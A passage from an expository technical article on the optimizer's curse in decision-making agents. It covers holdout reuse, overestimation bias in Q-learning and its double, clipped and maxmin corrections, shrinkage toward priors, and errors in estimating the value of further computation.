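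If the agent fixes all its candidates in advance, the upward bias in the best held-out score grows slowly with the number of candidates. For example, if 1,000 candidates guess at random on 10,000 held-out yes-or-no questions, each candidate's score has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the best one scores about 51.6%.

The damage is much greater if the agent uses the scores to build new candidates. It can reverse every answer of any candidate that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to 50.4%. It can then build a candidate that answers each question by majority vote of all 1,000. Each voter has a tiny advantage on these questions, and the vote combines these advantages, so the new candidate scores about 60% on the held-out set. It would still score 50% on new questions. An agent that keeps adjusting a program according to its held-out score can do something similar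 by accident.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *The reusable holdout* that limited, noisy feedback can prevent overfitting to a held-out set. Their method compares a candidate's score on the data used to build it with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns only the first score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The theory comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any answer can depend on a single item. An agent that has learned little about individual items can't fit them much better than it would fit new ones. With suitable noise, the number of questions the agent can ask without overfitting grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out items. With exact answers, it can overfit after about as many questions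 as there are items.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for competitions that rank programs by their held-out scores. The ladder mechanism reports a new score only if it beats the best so far by at least a fixed step $\eta$, and rounds it to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. For $k$ candidates and $n$ held-out items, they prove that the probability of the reported best score ever being more than $\varepsilon + \eta$ away from the best true score so far is at most

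$$\exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta} + 2\right)\ln\tfrac{4k}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

The bound holds because scores between 0 and 1 can improve by a full step at most $1/\eta$ times, and the agent learns almost nothing between improvements. With 10,000 items, 1,000 candidates and a step of 5 percentage points, the error is at most about 16 points with 95% probability. This is loose, since the majority vote gained only 10 points even with exact scores. But for a million candidates the bound rises only to about 19 points, while a majority vote with exact scores would produce a candidate that scores almost 100%.

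The ladder does much better against the majority vote than its bound guarantees. The random candidates' scores differ by about half a point, so none beats the previous best by 5 points, and the agent never finds out which ones to reverse. The 5-point step also hides real progress, because a candidate that is truly 3 points better does not register as an improvement. Blum and Hardt therefore also give a version that sets the step according to how much the new candidate's results differ from those of the previous best.

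## Double estimators in value learning

An agent that simulates its options estimates each value directly from the results. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error, build their estimates partly from other estimates. Each time, they use the highest of several estimates, so the optimizer's curse enters the learning process repeatedly.

The standard example is Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent moves between states, such as positions in a maze, and in each state its options are actions. For every state $s$ and action $a$ it stores a value estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it will collect if it takes $a$ now and the best actions afterward. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it makes the update

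$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward it. Suppose the old estimate is 8, the reward is 1, and the actions in the next state have estimates of 7, 9 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 8.2.

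The target should contain the true value of the best action in $s'$. That value is unknown, so the agent uses its highest estimate, which tends to be too high.

### How overestimates build up

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this error for a single update. If $n$ actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

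$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

This is because $n$ such errors divide the range into $n+1$ gaps of equal average length, so the largest error is, on average, one gap below the top. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 1$, the overestimate is 0.67. The overestimate disappears if one action is so much better than the rest that errors cannot change which action has the highest estimate. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected larger overestimates in navigation, where many moves lead to places of similar value, than in games, where few moves are good.

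The agent then stores the inflated target as its estimate for the preceding state, and that estimate goes into the target for the state before it. If every state has five equally good actions and every stored estimate gets a fresh error of the same size, the average bias $b_k$ after $k$ steps back follows

$$b_k = \gamma\,(b_{k-1} + c), \qquad b_0 = 0.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the bias is 0.6 one step back, 1.14 two steps back and 3.9 ten steps back, and it levels off at 6. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it levels off at 66. Each step back adds its own error, so the biases can add up in full until discounting limits the total. In a decision tree with errors only at the end points, the bias grows at most with the square root of the number of layers.

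Thrun and Schwartz saw such growth when they used Q-learning to steer a simulated robot around an obstacle. The highest possible reward was 1, but with one type of neural network the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets.

### One set of estimates to choose, another to value

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt proposed a remedy based on sample splitting. The agent keeps two sets of value estimates, A and B, each based on its own share of the data. It finds the action $a^*$ with the highest estimate in A, then uses B's estimate for that action. Van Hasselt called this the double estimator, and called taking the maximum of one set the single estimator.

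Suppose both sets are unbiased and independent of each other, and let $v_j$ be the true value of action $j$. B's errors have no influence on the choice, so

$$E\left[\hat v^B_{a^*}\right] = \sum_j P(a^* = j)\, v_j \;\le\; \max_j v_j.$$

The sum is a weighted average of the true values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if A is certain to pick an action that is best or tied for best.

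The double estimator therefore matches the true value of the action it picks on average, but underestimates the value of the best action. The average shortfall equals the expected regret, because the estimate minus the best action's value is disappointment minus regret, and disappointment here averages zero. The shortfall doesn't matter to a company that wants to know what its chosen project will earn, but it matters in Q-learning, because $Q(s,a)$ is supposed to be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then the best action in the next state.

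The table compares the two estimators for two actions with normal errors. The single estimator uses all the data, so each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The double estimator splits the same data in half, which raises the standard deviation to 1.41. Both biases are relative to the best action's true value.

| Gap between the true values | Bias of single estimator | Bias of double estimator |
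|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.31 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.20 |

The double estimator is unbiased when the actions are equally good, which is when the single estimator is most biased. Once the gap between the actions' values reaches 1, the double estimator has the larger bias.

### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning stores two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$. After each step the agent picks one of them at random to update. If it picks $Q^A$, it calculates

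$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a'),$$

$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s,a)\right].$$

If it picks $Q^B$, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, which keeps the two tables' errors mostly separate. They aren't fully separate because each table learns from targets that contain the other's values. The agent can still use both tables to choose actions, for instance by averaging them.

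Van Hasselt proves that both tables converge to the correct values if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Ordinary Q-learning converges under similar conditions, so the two methods differ in how wrong their estimates are before convergence, which can take a very long time.

In one of van Hasselt's experiments, an agent playing roulette could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, each losing about 5 cents on average, or walk away with $0. After each bet it faced the same choice again, so any overestimate became part of the next update's target. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, the Q-learning agent still valued the bets at more than $20 each. Double Q-learning came much closer to the true value of about −$0.05.

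### Double DQN on Atari games

A table can't hold every possible screen of a video game. DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 program, used a neural network instead and learned to play many Atari games at a human level. It calculated its targets with a copy of that network, called the target network, which it refreshed every 10,000 steps. This kept the targets from shifting with every update.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted rewards its best policy earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games tested, by widely varying amounts. The games were deterministic, so random rewards weren't the cause, but any kind of estimation error is enough to produce overestimation. Van Hasselt et al. prove that if $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero and have an average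 square of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With five actions and $C = 1$, the overestimate is always at least 0.5.

The remedy, Double DQN, changes one step of the calculation. The current network picks the action in the next state, and the target network supplies that action's value. The scores in the table are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

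| Test on 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes of play, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | |
| 5 minutes of play, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | |
| 30 minutes, starting from points in human games, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| 30 minutes, starting from points in human games, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The gains were uneven. In the five-minute test, the score for Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, while the score for Centipede fell from 63% to 21%.

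The two networks in Double DQN are not independent. The target network is an older version of the current one, and both have learned from much the same experience, so they often overestimate the same actions. Immediately after the current network is copied to the target network, the two are identical and Double DQN is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore copied the network a third as often in their tuned version, which also included some other changes.

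### Two networks that learn from each other

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured how much bias this leaves. In their tests on 57 Atari games, the tuned Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their own algorithm returns to the original design of double Q-learning, training two value functions that each supply the values for the other's targets. It trains them on different random batches of stored experience, although they share all but the last layer of one neural network. It also updates them half as often as Double DQN updates its single function, which made training more stable.

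The new algorithm overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored better in 47. The average score over the middle half of all runs rose by 31%. In a test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the new algorithm's number of updates to match Double DQN's. It still overestimated less, so slower training doesn't explain the improvement in its estimates.

Making the two functions more independent by using entirely separate networks reduced overestimation so much that the estimates were often too low, and the gain in scores shrank from 31% to 23%. When each network also had its own store of experience, the estimates fell further and the scores became much worse. Functions that share layers and data make more of the same errors, but each also learns more from the same amount of play.

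These measurements compare the estimates with the rewards the agent later earned, and a double estimator's value for the action it picks should be correct on average. One likely reason for the underestimates is that the agent acts on the average of its two functions. The average is less noisy than either function alone, so the agent chooses better actions than those used to compute the targets.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

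Clipped double Q-learning relies on caution more than on independence. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced it in 2018 for tasks such as robot control, where an action is a continuous quantity like a force and the agent can't list all the actions to find the best one. A separate network, called the actor, proposes an action $a'$ for the next state, and two value networks learn toward the same target,

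$$r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big).$$

The actor learns to propose actions with high value estimates, so it tends to find overrated ones even though the formula contains no maximum. Taking the lower of two estimates counteracts this by biasing the result downward. For an action chosen in advance, the lower of two estimates with independent normal errors is 0.56 standard deviations too low on average. If the two errors are identical, taking the lower estimate changes nothing. As Nagarajan and colleagues point out, the two value networks learn from the same data, so they are less independent than the two tables in double Q-learning.

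Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, made the degree of caution adjustable. Their agent keeps $N$ sets of estimates, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and then uses the highest of these in the target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i} Q^i(s',a').$$

For $M$ equally good actions, with independent errors spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, they derive the bias of the target as

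$$\gamma\tau\left[1 - 2\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k + 1/N}\right].$$

With five actions, the expression in brackets is +0.67 for one set of estimates, which is ordinary Q-learning. It is +0.26 for two sets, almost exactly zero for three and −0.18 for four. Each additional set increases $\tau$ because it leaves less data for the others, but the increase in $\tau$ doesn't change the sign of the bias.

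The best $N$ depends on how many actions have values close to the best. If one action is clearly better than the others, the maximum adds no bias, and any $N$ above 1 makes the target too low. A single $N$ for a whole problem will therefore make targets too low in some states and too high in others.

### How underestimates can trap the agent

Low targets can keep an agent from finding the best policy. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows this in an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the first state, the agent can earn 1.1 by staying or 1 by moving to the second state, where it earns 1 per step forever. Staying every time is worth 110, and moving is worth 100. Each update adds an independent error between −1 and 1.

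The agent can miss a difference of 10, even with errors of at most 1, because staying once contributes only 0.1 of it. The other 9.9 comes from staying again at every later step. Suppose the agent currently values the first state at 100.16. Staying then appears to be worth $1.1 + 0.99 \times 100.16 = 100.26$, against 100 for moving. With errors of up to 1 in each estimate, the agent picks staying only 62% of the time. The double estimator correctly values that mixture of choices at 100.16, so on average the agent's estimate doesn't change.

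Ren and colleagues prove that every such resting point in their model of double Q-learning is the true value of some policy that chooses with noise. The agent's estimate is accurate for the way it would currently choose, so it doesn't learn how much better it could do. A run of lucky errors can move it away from the resting point, but this may take a long time. Ren and colleagues simulated the example 1,000 times with normally distributed errors, and after 200,000 iterations nearly a third of the runs had not reached the best policy. Clipped double Q-learning has the same problem in a slightly different example. It is unknown whether ordinary Q-learning can also have several resting points.

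As a remedy, Ren and colleagues calculate a second estimate from a simplified model of the agent's recorded experience and use whichever estimate is higher. In the two-state example, a lower limit of 100.5 on the first state's value was enough to free the agent, and the method also improved scores on many Atari games. Because the method takes a maximum again, errors in the simplified model could make the targets too high. Ren and colleagues limit this risk by making the model deliberately conservative.

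### Many equally good actions

Underestimation also occurs in cases the proof seems to rule out. In a test by Lan and colleagues, the agent could stop and earn nothing or continue to a state with eight actions, whose rewards varied randomly around the same average. When that average was positive, continuing was correct. Ordinary Q-learning learned to continue fastest, while double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the average was negative, double Q-learning was the fastest to learn to stop.

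Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, measured the errors in a similar problem with more actions. Every action earned a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, then returned the agent to the same state. The discount factor was 0.95. The correct value of every action is 0, and the table shows the algorithms' estimates for the best action at the end of training.

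| Number of actions | Q-learning | Double Q-learning | Maxmin Q-learning with two tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +24.6 | −27.4 | +4.5 |
| 40 | +32.8 | −40.2 | +8.5 |
| 60 | +36.7 | −48.9 | +10.8 |
| 80 | +39.6 | −53.5 | +12.2 |

All the actions are equally good, so the agent can't pick a wrong one, and the double estimator should be unbiased. But the proof assumes that the estimates in both tables are unbiased, and selective sampling probably makes them too low, as Nie and colleagues found in bandit problems. This bias then accumulates through the targets. With a discount factor of 0.95, a bias of about −2.8 per update would be enough to produce −53.

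Li and colleagues propose a compromise between the two algorithms. One table picks the $K$ actions with the highest estimates, and the target uses the other table's highest estimate among those $K$. With $K = 1$ this is double Q-learning, and as $K$ grows the bias rises from negative to positive. For 80 actions, $K = 6$ gave an average of −0.6, and for 20 actions, the best $K$ was 3. Li and colleagues could identify these settings because they knew the true value was 0, but an agent in a new problem would not know the true value.

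### Adjusting the correction from state to state

An agent can also let its own data determine how strong the correction should be. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, use algorithms that learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the average. When updating $Q^A$, their method replaces the next state's value in the target with

$$\beta\, Q^A(s',a^*) + (1-\beta)\, Q^B(s',a^*),$$

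where $a^*$ is again the action with the highest estimate in $Q^A$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary Q-learning and $\beta = 0$ gives double Q-learning. The agent compares the variance of future rewards for the action it is updating with the average variance across all actions in that state. If the ratio is above 1.25 it sets $\beta$ to 0.25, if the ratio is below 0.75 it sets $\beta$ to 0.75, and otherwise it uses 0.5.

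The variance of rewards is only a rough guide to the error in an estimate, because it stays high for an action with very random rewards even after the agent has tried it a million times. By then, though, the two tables should nearly agree, so the weights hardly matter.

On ten Atari games, Döring and colleagues found that the mixture did better overall than either of the methods it combines, and it never failed completely on a game. It also outperformed both methods on five simulated robot tasks, but clipped double Q-learning did far better on those. The mixed value always lies between the two estimates for the chosen action, so it is never lower than the estimate clipping would use.

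## When overestimation changes what the agent does

Overestimating its chosen option harms an agent only if the error also changes what the agent does. Reducing overestimation raised scores in most Atari games but lowered them in some, so more accurate estimates don't guarantee better play.

### When the order stays the same

Suppose the agent has to take one of its options, the same prior applies to all of them, and all the estimates have the same error variance. Shrinkage then pulls every estimate toward the same prior mean and keeps the same fraction $w$ of the distance. For any two options, the corrected values differ by

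$$\tilde v_i - \tilde v_j = w\,(\hat v_i - \hat v_j).$$

Since $w$ is positive, the option with the higher estimate also has the higher corrected value. The agent makes the same choice with or without the correction, so its regret, the value it loses by missing the best option, is also the same. Noise still sometimes leads it to a worse option, but the correction can't prevent that.

The prior doesn't have to be normal. If the errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, then for any prior

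$$\frac{d}{d\hat v}\,E[v \mid \hat v] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v \mid \hat v)}{\sigma^2},$$

where the numerator is the agent's remaining uncertainty about the true value once it knows the estimate. A variance can't be negative, so a higher estimate never has a lower corrected value.

The options do need to share a prior. Suppose a company's new products are worth 6 on average, extensions of its old ones are worth 10 on average, and $w$ is one half for both. A new product with an estimate of 12 has a corrected value of 9, while an extension with an estimate of 11 has a corrected value of 10.5, so the correction reverses their ranking.

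A similar rule holds for learned values. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if all of an agent's values were too high by the same amount, its preferences would stay the same and its policy should be no worse. But overestimates usually differ between states. Suppose one route leads to a junction with two exits, worth 10.5 each, and another to a junction with ten exits, worth 10 each. If the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 11.06 at the first junction and 11.54 at the second. The agent can't pick a wrong exit at either junction, but if it learns the routes' values from these averages, it will prefer the worse route.

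### Estimates of unequal precision

Shrinkage can also change the order of the options when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Option A is estimated at 10, with an error standard deviation of 5, and option B is estimated at 8, with an error standard deviation of 1. Shrinkage keeps 26% of A's distance from the prior mean and 90% of B's, so A's corrected value is 6.3 and B's is 7.7. An agent that takes the estimates at face value picks A and gets 1.4 less on average than if it had picked B. A's estimate would have to exceed 15.2 for A to be the better choice.

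The table shows the average result over all the options this prior describes, when half the estimates have the larger error and half have the smaller one.

| Number of options | Value the agent expects at face value | Value it gets | Value it would get by ranking on posterior means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

With two options, the forecast is too high by about 1.6, but the agent loses only 0.2 through bad choices, because ranking by estimate and ranking by posterior mean disagree in just 18% of decisions. With twenty options, the loss rises to 1.5. The option with the highest estimate then comes from the noisy half about 86% of the time, while the option with the highest posterior mean comes from the precise half equally often.

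*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a similar model, published by James March in 1991. In March's model, firms compete for the top position in an industry, and they differ in both their average results and how much their results vary. As the number of competitors grows without limit, the winner is likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average.

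Selective deliberation examines some options more than others, so its estimates differ in precision. If one simulation has an error with a standard deviation of 5, the average of 25 simulations has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Option A could therefore be a plan that the agent has simulated once, and option B a plan that it has simulated 25 times.

The same thing happens in calculations without randomness. Van Hasselt and colleagues took ten actions that were equally good in every state and fitted a curve to each action's exact values at a few selected states. The errors were larger where the selected states were further apart, and at almost every state, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value.

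If an agent drops options after a bad start, its noisy estimates will mostly be low, and it won't choose those options. Shrinkage raises these estimates. Suppose the agent abandons a plan after a single result of 3, while its current leader averages 4 over 25 simulations. With the same prior, the corrected values are 4.5 and 4.1, so the abandoned plan is the better choice. The agent is more likely to choose an option with a noisy estimate if it discovers the option late, gets one very good result and runs out of time.

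### When the best result is a bad sign

So far the agent has known how precise each estimate is. If it doesn't know this, an extremely high estimate can be evidence of low precision. Suppose the prior is the same, but half the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, half have errors with a standard deviation of 10, and the agent can't tell which is which. An estimate of 10 then has a posterior mean of 7.5, while an estimate of 15 has a posterior mean of only 6.1. A precise estimate would almost never be as high as 15, so an estimate of 15 is almost certainly one of the noisy ones.

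In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu studied this effect in people's careers. In one of their models, people with different levels of skill go through repeated trials, and early successes make later ones more likely. Liu and Tsay explain that people differ less in skill than in how much early success helps them later. The very top performers therefore tend to be the people whose early luck helped them most, and those just below the top have the highest expected skill. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a second model, in which random variation in performance has a similar effect.

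Liu and Tsay illustrate the prediction with 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single ranked between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. This supports the idea that a top hit can be a worse sign than a moderate one. However, if the researchers found the range from 22 to 30 by looking for the best follow-up results, its advantage is also subject to selection bias.

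Oikofuge also reports on a 2023 study of Swedish men that compared their scores on a military test of cognitive ability with their later earnings. Average scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor, then leveled off and dipped slightly at the very top. This pattern fits the model, but the test didn't measure motivation or social skills, and family background also affects who gets the best-paid jobs.

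The ranking can fail even when every option has the same error distribution, if that distribution has a long tail. Errors might be distributed this way when a process is usually accurate but occasionally misplaces a decimal point. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) consider options with a true value of either 0 or 1, each equally likely. The table gives the probability that an option's true value is 1, first for normal errors with standard deviation 1 and then for Cauchy errors, a standard long-tailed example.

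| Estimate | Normal errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 55% |

Suppose each option is worth either 0 or 1 and the estimates have Cauchy errors. An estimate of 10 then requires an enormous error in either case, so it provides little evidence about which value is correct. An option with an estimate of 2 is more likely to be worth 1, but an agent that takes estimates at face value would still choose the option with an estimate of 10.

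Denrell and colleagues simulated an industry of 50 firms in which a firm's performance was the sum of its skill and its luck. In every period, new firms replaced the 10% with the lowest performance. When each firm kept its initial luck and luck followed the Cauchy distribution, the share of skilled firms rose at first, then fell back toward one half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. But when firms drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising.

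An agent that narrows down a long list in several rounds faces the same problem. If it reuses the original scores in every round, a stricter cutoff may select mainly for large errors. If it simulates the remaining options again in each round, an option that got through by luck has to be lucky again each time to stay on the list.

### Whether to act at all

Many agents can reject every option they have studied. Berman and colleagues distinguish "pick-the-best" experiments, which have no default, from "champion-challenger" experiments, in which a company already has a well-tested version and will replace it only if the improvement justifies the cost of switching. In champion-challenger experiments, the decision depends on the size of the estimate as well as its rank.

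Suppose the prior mean is 0, the shrinkage weight is one half and the agent gives up 0.8 in value by acting. The option's expected value is half its estimate, so the agent should act only if the estimate exceeds 1.6. If it takes estimates at face value, it will act whenever the estimate exceeds 0.8. With an estimate of 1, for example, it expects to gain 0.2 but loses 0.3 on average.

With three options and prior and error variances of 1, the face-value agent acts in 64% of decisions. It expects an average gain of 0.64 per decision, including those in which it does nothing, but gets 0.07. An agent with the right threshold acts in 34% of decisions and gains an average of 0.13. Both agents rank the options in the same order, so the difference comes entirely from the face-value agent acting when it should have done nothing. A uniform overestimate is also harmful here because, even though it doesn't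 change the order, it pushes more options over the threshold.

In general, if the prior mean is $m$ and acting costs $k$, the estimate has to exceed

$$m + \frac{k - m}{w}.$$

This threshold is higher than the cost only if the cost is above the prior mean. If options are worth 2 on average and acting still costs 0.8, the threshold falls to −0.4. An agent that ignores the prior then turns down options it should take.

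Berman and colleagues warn that correcting for selection can also make a company too cautious. Many corrections make the estimate more variable, so a company that insists on clear statistical evidence of improvement may reject a challenger that is better. This is a serious drawback of methods like sample splitting. Shrinkage with a known weight instead makes the estimate less variable, and the threshold above requires only that the expected gain exceed the cost.

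### How much to commit

Even when the agent is right to act, an overestimate can lead it to commit too much. Suppose a company can run its chosen project at any scale $q$, earning $v$ per unit and paying a total cost of $q^2/2$. Its expected profit is highest when $q$ equals the expected value of $v$. If the estimate of $v$ is 2 and the corrected value is 1, the right scale is 1, with an expected profit of 0.5. If the company takes the estimate at face value, it chooses a scale of 2 and expects a profit of 2, but on average it breaks even.

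In this example, the expected loss is half the square of the overestimate, so doubling the overestimate quadruples the loss. The company would lose this amount even if the project were its only one or clearly the best of many, because the mistake is in the project's scale, not in which project it chose.

### Stopping at an option that looks good enough

Agents often stop deliberating when they find an option that meets some target. Suppose the values of options have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the errors in the agent's estimates also have a variance of 1. The agent simulates options one at a time and takes the first with an estimate of at least 1.5. About one option in seven passes, and those that pass are worth 1.11 on average. Because the agent believes it has reached its target, it stops and misses better options it would otherwise have found.

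If the agent requires a posterior mean of 1.5, a single simulation has to return at least 3, which happens for only one option in 59. The agent can save effort by simulating an option a second time whenever the first result is at least 1.5. The average of two results needs less shrinkage, so it only has to reach 2.25. This agent needs about 37 simulations on average to find an acceptable option, compared with 59 for an agent that waits for a single result of at least 3. Whether 37 simulations are worthwhile depends on how much effort they take.

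### Exploring and committing

An overestimate can also help an agent by drawing it toward options it should know more about. Lan and colleagues designed their test with eight equally good actions to show when this happens. Ordinary Q-learning's overestimates drew the agent toward those actions, which sped up learning when their average reward was positive and wasted visits when it was negative. Each reward fell within 1 of the average. The averages are +0.1 and −0.1 in the labels on the results, but +1 and −1 in the text. The smaller numbers are more plausible, because with the larger ones no reward could have had the opposite sign to the average.

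The underestimates did more harm than the overestimates. When the average was negative, the overestimates only delayed learning, and every method eventually reached the best policy. When the average was positive, double Q-learning's underestimates left it with a worse policy.

Lan and colleagues expect overestimates to be largest where rewards are most random, so the extra exploration helps only if those regions happen to be valuable. Noise can also do harm whether estimates are biased upward or downward. In a second test, an agent had to drive a car to a goal in as few steps as possible while the reward for each step was made increasingly random. With extremely noisy rewards, ordinary Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps and double Q-learning also became unstable, but Maxmin Q-learning was more stable. Lan and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, taking the lowest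 of eight or more estimates reduces variance, even though each estimate uses only a share of the data.

Many exploration methods deliberately favor uncertain options. UCB, for example, adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent learns more about an option. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this from the overestimation in Q-learning, which they describe as "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". Q-learning accidentally favors options whose estimates happened to be too high, and the agent treats those estimates as knowledge.

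An agent can, without contradiction, shrink an option's noisy estimate when deciding what to choose and add a bonus to the same option when deciding what to examine next. Options A and B from earlier have posterior means of 6.3 and 7.7, and posterior standard deviations of 2.6 and 0.9. If the agent has to commit now, it should take B. But A still has a 31% chance of being better, and its value is more uncertain, so it is more useful to study. Learning A's exact value before choosing would improve the decision by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.03 for B. An agent that adds one standard deviation to each posterior mean gets 8.9 for A and 8.6 for B, so it would examine A next.

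Information is useful only if the agent can still act on it. If the agent can try an option and then switch, the trial is partly exploration, and some bonus for uncertainty is justified. If the choice is final, the agent should drop the bonus and use the posterior means. UCT adds a bonus while it searches, then drops it and plays the move with the highest average. But it doesn't shrink those averages, so a move with few simulations and lucky results can still be chosen.

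## Errors in estimating the value of further computation

Options A and B from the previous section have posterior means of 6.3 and 7.7, so the agent should take B if it has to choose now. Simulating A again might change that choice, but it uses computation, so the agent needs to estimate how much it would help. Errors in this estimate can make the agent think for too long, stop too early or examine the wrong option.

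### What a computation is worth

Let $D$ be everything the agent has observed so far and $x$ the unknown result of a computation $a$. If the agent has to decide immediately after seeing $x$, then

$$\text{VOC}(a) = E\Big[\max_i E[v_i \mid D, x] \,\Big|\, D\Big] - \max_i E[v_i \mid D] - \text{cost}(a).$$

The first term is the average of the highest posterior mean after the computation, and the second is the highest posterior mean now.

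One more simulation of A, with an error standard deviation of 5, would raise its posterior mean above B's about 12% of the time, and otherwise the agent would still take B. Averaged over all results, the simulation improves the decision by about 0.07. The agent has already simulated B 25 times, so simulating it again would improve the decision by practically nothing. The agent should therefore simulate A if each simulation costs 0.05, but take B at once if each costs 0.10. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes this rule of stopping when no single simulation is worth its cost as fairly popular, and *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) also adopts it.

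Further computation doesn't change any option's posterior mean on average, because the agent's current belief already allows for every possible result. A's posterior mean, for example, will still average 6.3 after the simulation. But the agent cares about the highest posterior mean, which rises on average because the agent can switch options. Sezener and Dayan note that further computation can seem pointless when only the average change in each option's mean is considered.

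If the prior and error model are right, the expected rise in the highest posterior mean is a real gain, because that mean is free of the optimizer's curse both before and after the computation. Leaving aside the resources the computation uses, the expected gain can't be negative. Tuisov proves this by noting that the agent could always ignore the result and keep its original choice.

### Rises that are only partly real

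An agent that takes its estimates at face value will misjudge the gain from further computation. In the earlier example with three options, the prior mean is 0 and the prior and error variances are both 1, so the agent expects 0 from any choice before it simulates anything. The table shows the average results as it simulates every option equally often.

| Simulations of each option | Highest estimate at face value | True value of the chosen option |
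|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The first round raises the highest estimate by 1.20, of which 0.60 is real gain and 0.60 is selection error. An agent that learns the value of computation from these increases will think the round is worth twice as much as it is. If a round uses computation worth 0.80, the agent expects a net gain of 0.40 but loses 0.20 on average.

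In general, the rise in the highest raw estimate is $1/w$ times the actual gain, where $w$ is the shrinkage weight. Noisier simulations raise the highest raw estimate more but improve the decision less, so an agent that chose between simulators by this rise would prefer the less useful one.

The second round improves the decision by 0.09, but the highest estimate falls by 0.16 because the new results offset lucky earlier ones. An agent that judged by this change in its estimate would conclude that the second round did harm. The same mistake can lead an agent to start deliberating too readily and then stop too soon.

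An agent that uses posterior means avoids both errors if its prior is right. If the prior is too wide, the agent overestimates the gain before it starts. In this example, an agent that assumes a prior variance of 4 forecasts a gain of 1.51 from the first round, but the round is worth 0.60. If it assumes a variance of 0.25, which is too narrow, it forecasts only 0.19 and may never begin.

An estimate can also rise because it started out too pessimistic. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) studies an agent that plans its plays on several slot machines by looking ahead through possible results. Where its lookahead ends, the agent assumes that it will stop learning and stay with the machine that looks best. Godara and Alemán prove that, under this assumption, looking further ahead can only raise the estimated values. If the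 agent still makes the same play, the higher estimate does not increase its expected reward.

An agent can learn from outcomes instead of relying on its own estimates. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a version of VOC for choosing among reasoning strategies. After running a strategy, the agent observes its utility and how long it took, and can learn to predict each separately. In the three-option example, comparing actual results with and without the first round would reveal the true gain of 0.60.

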